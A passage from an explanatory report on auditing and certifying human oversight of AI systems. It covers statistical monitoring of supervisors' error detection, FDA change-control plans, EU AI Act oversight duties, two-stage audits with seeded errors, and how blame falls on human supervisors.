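The rule is poor at catching a small or gradual fall. A *cumulative sum* does better because it carries bad results forward. Each month, the certifier adds the number of missed errors to a running total, subtracts 22, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. The figure of 22 is halfway between the 20 misses expected at a detection rate of 90% and the 24 expected at 88%. A review starts when the total reaches 20. Okumura and colleagues used a cumulative-sum method to follow their endoscopists.

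| True detection rate | Average wait for the monthly alarm | Average wait for the cumulative alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (no fall) | 29 years | About 30 years |
| 88% | 27 months | 10 months |
| 85% | 3 months | 3 months |
| 80% | 1 month | 2 months |

If the true rate falls by half a percentage point a month, it will be 87% after six months, and the chance that the monthly rule has raised an alarm by then is only about 21%. Using both rules catches sudden falls quickly and slow ones sooner than the monthly rule alone would, but it also produces somewhat more false alarms.

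These figures assume that the seeded errors are equally hard every month. If differences in difficulty gave the true rate a standard deviation of 3 points, the monthly rule would raise a false alarm about every two years. The certifier can reduce this variation by keeping the mix of error types constant. A second chart should track the false-override rate.

One company can rarely seed 200 errors a month, so forty might seed 5 each and pool their results. But the pooled result could hide a failure at one company. If its supervisors caught nothing while the rest stayed at 90%, the total would fall only from 180 to about 175. Each company therefore also needs its own rule. With 5 seeded errors a month, the three-sigma rule triggers a review when supervisors catch 2 or fewer. A company whose rate stayed at 90% would have a false alarm about once in ten years, but if its rate fell to 60%, the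 rule would trigger a review in only about a third of months.

### Agreeing on updates in advance

If every update required a new certificate, providers might delay improvements or avoid certification. American medical-device law offers a compromise called a *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer describes future changes in its application to sell the device, and FDA reviews them together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance for devices that use AI. A plan has three parts:

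- *Description of modifications.* The manufacturer lists a small number of specific changes and says whether people or software will make them.
- *Modification protocol.* For each change, the manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against criteria fixed in advance and deliver the update.
- *Impact assessment.* The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination.

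If an update fails its criteria, the manufacturer must record the failure and withhold the update. A change outside the plan usually needs a new application. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar transcript, gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers while a doctor looks on. Its plan allows faster detection if accuracy stays above a set level. A retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate needs no new application, but a change in the dose of the accompanying imaging drug does.

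Those criteria concern only the software. If the highlights appear sooner, doctors might search less for themselves. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI. FDA does suggest that manufacturers consider whether a change needs testing with users, but a plan for a supervisor-relative claim should make this a condition of release. For the billing agent, it might include:

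| Planned change | Condition for release without a new certificate |
|---|---|
| Retraining on recent billing data | No kind of harmful change becomes more common, and supervisors reach the certified rates on the new version's errors |
| New wording in the preview | Fifteen engineers test it, and none makes a dangerous error because of the wording |
| More proposed changes per day | The deployer adds supervisors, so that each still reviews at most 25 |
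| Permission to issue refunds | Outside the plan, so the provider needs a new certificate |

The plan should also state what training the supervisors get before an update reaches them and what result would make the provider restore the old version. The FDA asks manufacturers whether users can decline an update. A deployer whose supervisors haven't finished their training should at least be able to postpone the update.

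If each update is allowed to lower the detection rate by 2 points, five updates could take it from 90% to 80%. The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor, and the same comparison should apply to supervisors' results.

These plans have little track record yet. Most makers of AI-enabled devices did not use them between 2023 and 2025, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

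### What to do after an alarm

The certifier should first check whether the measurement is at fault, for example because the month's seeded errors were unusually hard. But the deployer shouldn't wait for a full explanation before limiting the harm. Suppose the billing supervisors' overall detection rate has fallen from 84% to 75%. On average, 3.75 harmful changes now get through, and the claim allows 3. The company has four main options:

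- *Retrain the supervisors.* This suits a loss of skill or an unfamiliar kind of error. It won't help much if they are overworked, and the claim remains false until the training has worked.
- *Reduce the agent's autonomy.* If the company stops the agent from changing prices, the 4 wrong charges disappear. If supervisors catch 75% of the other 11 harmful changes, 2.75 get through. Requiring approval for more actions could backfire by adding to the supervisors' workload.
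- *Add a second check.* A second reviewer has to catch at least a fifth of what the first misses, which the company should confirm with seeded errors.
- *Suspend the agent.* This is the right choice if a missed error could do severe or permanent damage, or if nothing else can restore the claim quickly.

If the alarm follows an update, restoring the previous version may be the quickest remedy, provided that the supervisors can still work with it.

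Suspension is also risky if people have lost the skills to do the work themselves. If the Polish result reflects a real loss of skill, a hospital that switched off a faulty system might perform worse than it did before adopting it. This is another reason to measure unaided skill in advance and to keep enough trained staff to take over.

### Who must be told

The certificate should list who must be told about an alarm and by when, since each party sees only part of the problem. The deployer should tell its supervisors immediately, so they know which errors they have been missing, and should also report the alarm to the provider and the certifier. The provider should warn other deployers that use the same version, unless the cause is clearly local, such as a staff shortage. If the certificate lapses, the certifier should correct the public record and tell everyone who relies on the certificate,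 including insurers and any regulator that accepted it.

FDA's guidance covers part of this for medical devices. Manufacturers should tell users how an update changes the device's performance and which known problems it fixes. FDA may also require a plan to include notification if the device doesn't work as intended after a planned change.

People the missed errors may have harmed also need to know. If the billing supervisors' detection rate was 75% for two months before the alarm, about 7 or 8 harmful changes got through. The company should recheck the roughly 2,000 changes the agent proposed in that time, starting with those its supervisors approved. It should then refund customers who paid too much and tell anyone whose data outsiders could see.

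## Auditing legal duties of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act will soon require human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or control the safety of a medical device. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer et al.) reports that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific rules. An auditor who checks these duties has to find out whether the supervisors can catch the system's errors, but the Act does not specify a detection rate they must meet.

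### What the Act requires of each party

The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the provider's duty. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, it must enable the overseers to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
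- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

The provider has to identify suitable oversight measures before the system goes on sale. It builds some of them into the system and leaves others for the deployer to carry out. For example, the provider of an AI tool that assesses loan applications might build a screen that shows the income and debts behind each recommendation, and tell the lender to give each loan officer at most 40 cases a day.

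A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of suspects. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception may remove the second check where people need it most. Where the rule does apply, an auditor should ask whether the second person sees the first one's answer before deciding, since a second check adds little if both people make the same mistakes.

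The deployer's duties are on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Under paragraph 2, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act doesn't define what is necessary. For the loan officers, a reasonable reading might be:

- *Competence:* they can recognise a debt that the tool has counted twice.
- *Training:* they have practised on this tool's typical errors.
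- *Authority:* they can reverse a refusal without asking a manager.
- *Support:* they have enough time, and someone to consult about difficult cases.

The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Public bodies, lenders and some insurers must describe their oversight measures in an impact assessment before they first use the system, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*.

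None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), six days before the first high-risk duties were due to start.

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III: listed uses such as credit, hiring, education and biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
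| Annex I: AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. A provider that follows a *harmonised standard*, which the EU has officially recognised, is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. The European draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still under development in December 2025, according to *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA. An international standard on oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, was a committee draft when Langer and colleagues wrote in 2025. Unless the final versions include test methods and pass marks, auditors will have to choose and defend their own.

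### Nobody has to assess the two together

The provider assesses its system before sale, and for most uses listed in Annex III it does so alone. The text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, which predates the 2026 amendments, requires an outside body only for some biometric systems and for products that already need one. In a self-assessment, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documents, following the procedure in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*.

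When an AI lending system is assessed, the lender may not yet have chosen the loan officers who will oversee it, and nobody has to test them before they start work. Substantially modifying the system requires a new assessment, but replacing experienced officers with temporary staff doesn't modify the system.

Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe the oversight measures, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow those instructions. A provider could therefore include its supervisor specification in them, with the workload limit and the required detection rate. How far this would bind the lender is unclear, because Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when implementing the provider's measures. A lender might argue that this freedom lets it decide how many cases each officer handles.

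The two companies could settle the matter by contract. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a compliance consultant argues that Article 14 requires capability, but outsiders can observe only procedure, such as whether the deployer trained its staff. Bauer instead proposes a promise to pay if the human backup fails. If customers can prove only half of such failures, the payment must be twice the loss for them to break even on average. Some courts refuse to enforce payments well above the loss, and Bauer knows of no court that has enforced one because it helps maintain human backup skills.

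### Checklists and tests

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to check compliance. One is a checklist, with which the auditor confirms that the overseers know about automation bias, that they have had adequate training and that a stop button exists. This is cheap, but overseers who approve everything can still pass. The list also has no natural end, because an auditor could always add another required skill or a shorter maximum shift.

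An auditor can instead test oversight empirically, by having overseers work with the system for a set time and measuring how well they detect and correct its errors. This requires people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. One study is often not enough for a reliable conclusion, and small firms may be unable to afford such testing.

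Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by adding a test when the checklist gives no clear result. But a deployer with perfect paperwork would get a clear result, so it wouldn't trigger a test. In the knee-scan experiment, the researchers had warned the clinicians about the AI's errors, so the clinicians would have passed a checklist item on awareness, but they still missed a third of those errors. An auditor therefore also needs to test some of the deployers that pass the checklist.

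The Spanish guide shows how a regulator can recommend a good test of human oversight and still collect mostly documentation rather than test results. It proposes a "forced error" mode that makes the system produce wrong outputs on purpose. For instance, an insulin system might suggest an unsuitable dose, which the doctor would have to notice and correct. The provider builds this mode, and the deployer uses it in training and in tests before launch. But of the 32 documents the guide lists that can help show compliance, only one concerns forced errors, a manual that describes the function, and none records how many errors the supervisors caught.

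AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because they could cause harm in live use. That is a sensible default, but a deployer can also seed errors in ordinary work if its software reliably blocks each seeded action.

### A two-stage audit

Suppose the lender has 12 loan officers, who review every refusal that the AI tool recommends. In the first stage, the auditor reads documents, interviews staff and watches them work. Useful questions ask for evidence that a deployer can't easily write the night before:

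| Subject | Ask the provider | Ask the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Typical errors | Which errors does the tool make most often, and where do the instructions list them? | Can an officer describe three of them without notes? |
| Automation bias | How often did test users accept a wrong recommendation? | Do officers form a view before they see the recommendation? |
| Interpretation | What did test users think a score of 70 meant? | What does this officer think it means? |
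| Override | Does an override survive the tool's next update of the file? | When did an officer last reverse a refusal, and what happened? |
| Stopping | What happens to unfinished applications? | Can the officer on duty stop the tool now, in a drill? |
| Support | What workload did the provider assume? | How many cases did each officer review last Tuesday? |

Some answers end the audit at once. If officers can't reverse a refusal, measuring how many errors they notice is pointless. But if evidence is missing, the auditor can give the lender a few weeks to produce it.

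In the second stage, each officer receives 10 fictional cases over three months, each seeded with an error such as a misread income or someone else's debt. At 40 cases a day each, the officers review about 29,000 cases in that time, so the 120 seeded ones remain rare. The auditor sets the pass mark in advance. The lower 95% confidence bound for the detection rate must be at least 80%, and officers may wrongly reverse at most 10% of correct refusals. An officer who catches 5 or fewer of the 10 errors needs retraining even if the team passes.

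Two invented lenders with equally good paperwork might get these results:

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | Passes | Passes |
| Seeded errors caught | 106 of 120 (88%) | 41 of 120 (34%) |
| 95% bound | At least 82% | At most 42% |
| Correct refusals wrongly reversed | 4% | 1% |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

An audit of legal duties of human oversight can be smaller than a test for a product certificate because it covers everyone who does the oversight job, but each new officer has to take the same test.

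Testing every deployer may still take too much time. Suppose an authority oversees 100 lenders, and the first stage takes 2 days per lender and the second takes 15. Running both stages on every lender takes 1,700 days. If 30 lenders fail the first stage and the authority runs the second on a random half of the rest, the total falls to 725 days. A lender whose oversight exists only on paper then has a 50% chance of a second-stage test in any year, and an 88% chance of at least one in three years.

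Auditors can use signs of paper compliance to decide whom to test first:

- *An organisational chart is the main evidence.* IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often point to one and assume it is enough.
- *The hours don't add up.* If one named overseer reviews 400 decisions a day and the policy allows five minutes for each, the work would take 33 hours.
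- *Staff have certificates of attendance, but nobody tested them.*
- *The reasons for approval are identical in hundreds of cases.*
- *The justification is newer than the system.* Langer and colleagues warn that in hindsight a company can defend almost any arrangement as the best possible one.

### Less testing in exchange for human review

*Annex 22*, a draft rule by PIC/S and the European Commission for AI in critical steps of medicine manufacturing, links the testing of a model to the monitoring of its supervisor. Under clause 3.3, a manufacturer that tests a model less because the model advises a human operator would have to include the operator's responsibility in the description of the model's use, and monitor the operator's training and consistency "like any other manual process". Clause 10.5 adds that the manufacturer would have to keep records, and that the operator may have to check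 every output.

Another clause requires the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. A factory that has never measured its human inspectors' performance would have to do so first. It could then use the same measurements to judge how well people supervise the model.

The monitoring clause has a loophole because it applies only where the manufacturer has reduced the testing, and the draft doesn't define how much testing is normal. A manufacturer could claim that it tested the model fully and leave its operators unmonitored.

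Watching individual operators isn't always enough. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a tool that rated the risk of production problems. Its developers had trained it at a factory that made sterile products, but the company also used it at a packaging site. The tool looked for words such as "sterile", didn't find them, and rated every problem at that site low or medium, including some that were high-risk. The quality team approved each rating because it looked plausible. Someone noticed the error only after comparing several months of ratings across sites.

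A simple statistical check could have shown that something was wrong. If 10% of problems at a site are normally high-risk, the chance that 50 in a row are low or medium is about 0.5%. Auditors should therefore check who looks at the pattern of decisions as well as who approves each one. The company in Bhandari's example now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it wasn't trained on.

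The annex was still a draft in November 2026. It had received about 1,300 comments, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) expected a final text by the end of the year. The draft bars generative AI from critical uses, but EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* page on a workshop in June and July shows that the agency is reconsidering this. EMA asked experts how much human oversight is still necessary when a system has technical guardrails, and whether some decisions are too critical for generative AI under any combination of oversight and guardrails.

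American law makes a similar trade without the monitoring. Under a 2016 statute, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device, so its makers don't need FDA's permission to sell it. The software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
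- It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. It doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, as long as the other conditions are met. The guidance still treats urgent decisions as a problem, because a clinician may have no time to review the recommendation independently.

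The exemption depends on what clinicians *can* review. Nobody has to measure whether they do or how many errors they catch, and the maker also avoids FDA's human-factors validation. A doctor with six minutes per patient might accept every recommendation, even if the software gives a perfect explanation for each one. In defence of the exemption, doctors already have licences and can face malpractice claims, and a full FDA review of every electronic drug reference would cost a lot for little benefit. That argument is weaker for software that proposes a treatment for a particular patient. A clinic that relies on such software could reasonably monitor its doctors as factories would monitor their operators under Annex 22.

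The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems take the opposite approach to the American exemption. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, they state that human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk, so a company can't escape the duties by adding a reviewer.

### Do oversight rules do more harm than good?

The researcher Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that such rules can make matters worse. Green examined 41 policies. Some banned decisions made solely by a machine, some preserved the discretion of officials, and others demanded "meaningful" human input. Green's argument has three steps:

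1. Experiments show that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them.
2. The policies nevertheless make it seem safe to use flawed or controversial algorithms, because a person appears to be in control.
3. Agencies and vendors can then blame that person for the harm and avoid responsibility for their decision to use the algorithm.

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and reject the proposal.

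Evidence can settle only the first step, which doesn't hold everywhere. The clinicians in the knee study, for example, were more accurate with the AI than without it. Lender A's officers would meet Green's demand for evidence, but Lender B's would not. The burden of proof therefore seems right even for someone more hopeful about supervisors than Green is. It would also suit private companies, because their customers and job applicants usually have no say in which systems the companies use.

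In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier criticise how the Act treats automation bias. Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling people to be aware of the bias, but the bias also comes from the design of the system and from working conditions, which the deployer largely controls. An authority would also struggle to prove that somebody was not aware enough. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself, and they want the technical standards to refer to current research on it. An auditor can already measure the bias with the comparison described earlier.

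Financial regulators have more practical doubts. In February 2026, people from the industry told the Bank of England that the "human in the loop" model was breaking down as firms used more AI (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales*). In June, the bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that relying on a human for every action an agent takes was "unlikely to be realistic" (FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). Executives of the bank and of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, have suggested that overall accountability matters more (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

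These doubts mostly concern the approval of single actions, which Article 14 doesn't require. It requires measures that fit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes a bank whose anti-fraud system monitors more than 80 million signals a day, too many for people to check one by one. Instead, the system proposes rules for detecting fraud, and specialists approve each rule before it takes effect. Card fraud losses over six months were more than 20% lower than a year earlier, and the system had helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's rules. These figures don't show how many bad rules the specialists stopped, so an auditor would still want to plant some among the proposals as a test.

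Some regulators still want human checks on AI. The European Banking Authority has been meeting national authorities to make sure bankers adequately oversee work AI now does, including routine back-office tasks, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026).

Defenders of oversight rules can also point out that the AI Act requires a sound system as well as a supervisor. The provider has separate duties on accuracy, robustness and risk management, and Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that remain. The rules also help supervisors, since a loan officer whose manager wants faster decisions can cite the legal duty to give supervisors authority and support. And a person who has wrongly lost a loan may need a supervisor who can reverse the decision, even if the supervisor would not have noticed the error unprompted.

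Whether these benefits outweigh Green's objection depends mostly on enforcement. If authorities accept organisational charts as evidence, the Act will lend credibility to oversight that doesn't work, as Green fears. If they demand test results, Article 14's requirement of "effective" oversight could be a useful legal basis for refusing weak systems.

### When the supervisor takes the blame

Article 26 binds the deployer, not the individual supervisor. Under other laws, a supervisor can still face dismissal, a negligence claim or the loss of a professional licence, even if they had no real chance of catching the error.

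In the billing agent's test, the preview showed prices without tax and hid a wrong charge. Suppose the same thing happens in service and thousands of customers pay too much. The log shows that a named engineer approved the change. The provider points to its instructions, which require a human check, and the employer points to the engineer's training certificate and power to reject changes. Each document is accurate, but together they make the engineer look like the cause. The wrong charge also seems obvious in hindsight, because everyone now knows where to look.

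Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

A fatal accident in Arizona shows how unevenly blame can fall on a supervisor and a company when both are at fault. In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking away from the road. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. US accident investigators had criticised Uber for failing to guard against its drivers predictably losing attention.

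New EU rules on defective products may shift some liability towards providers. Member states have to adopt them by 9 December 2026. As Bauer explains, courts will be able to presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. But the rules cover injuries, damage to property and lost data, so someone who was wrongly refused a loan would probably need to claim under a different law. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI in 2025.

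A supervisor specification can help protect the supervisor, because it states how many errors a competent person will miss. The billing specification requires supervisors to catch 60% of wrong charges. With 4 wrong charges a month, a team that exactly meets this requirement will approve about 19 a year. An employer that accepted this rate can't fairly treat each of the 19 as negligence. It should ask whether the supervisor followed the agreed procedure, and whether other qualified people catch the same error when they see the same screen.

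To answer those questions, the deployer has to record what the supervisor saw, how long they had and how many other cases they reviewed that day. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short, since an injured person can often sue years later. An auditor should check that the deployer keeps these records for as long as a claim is possible, and that the supervisor can get a copy.
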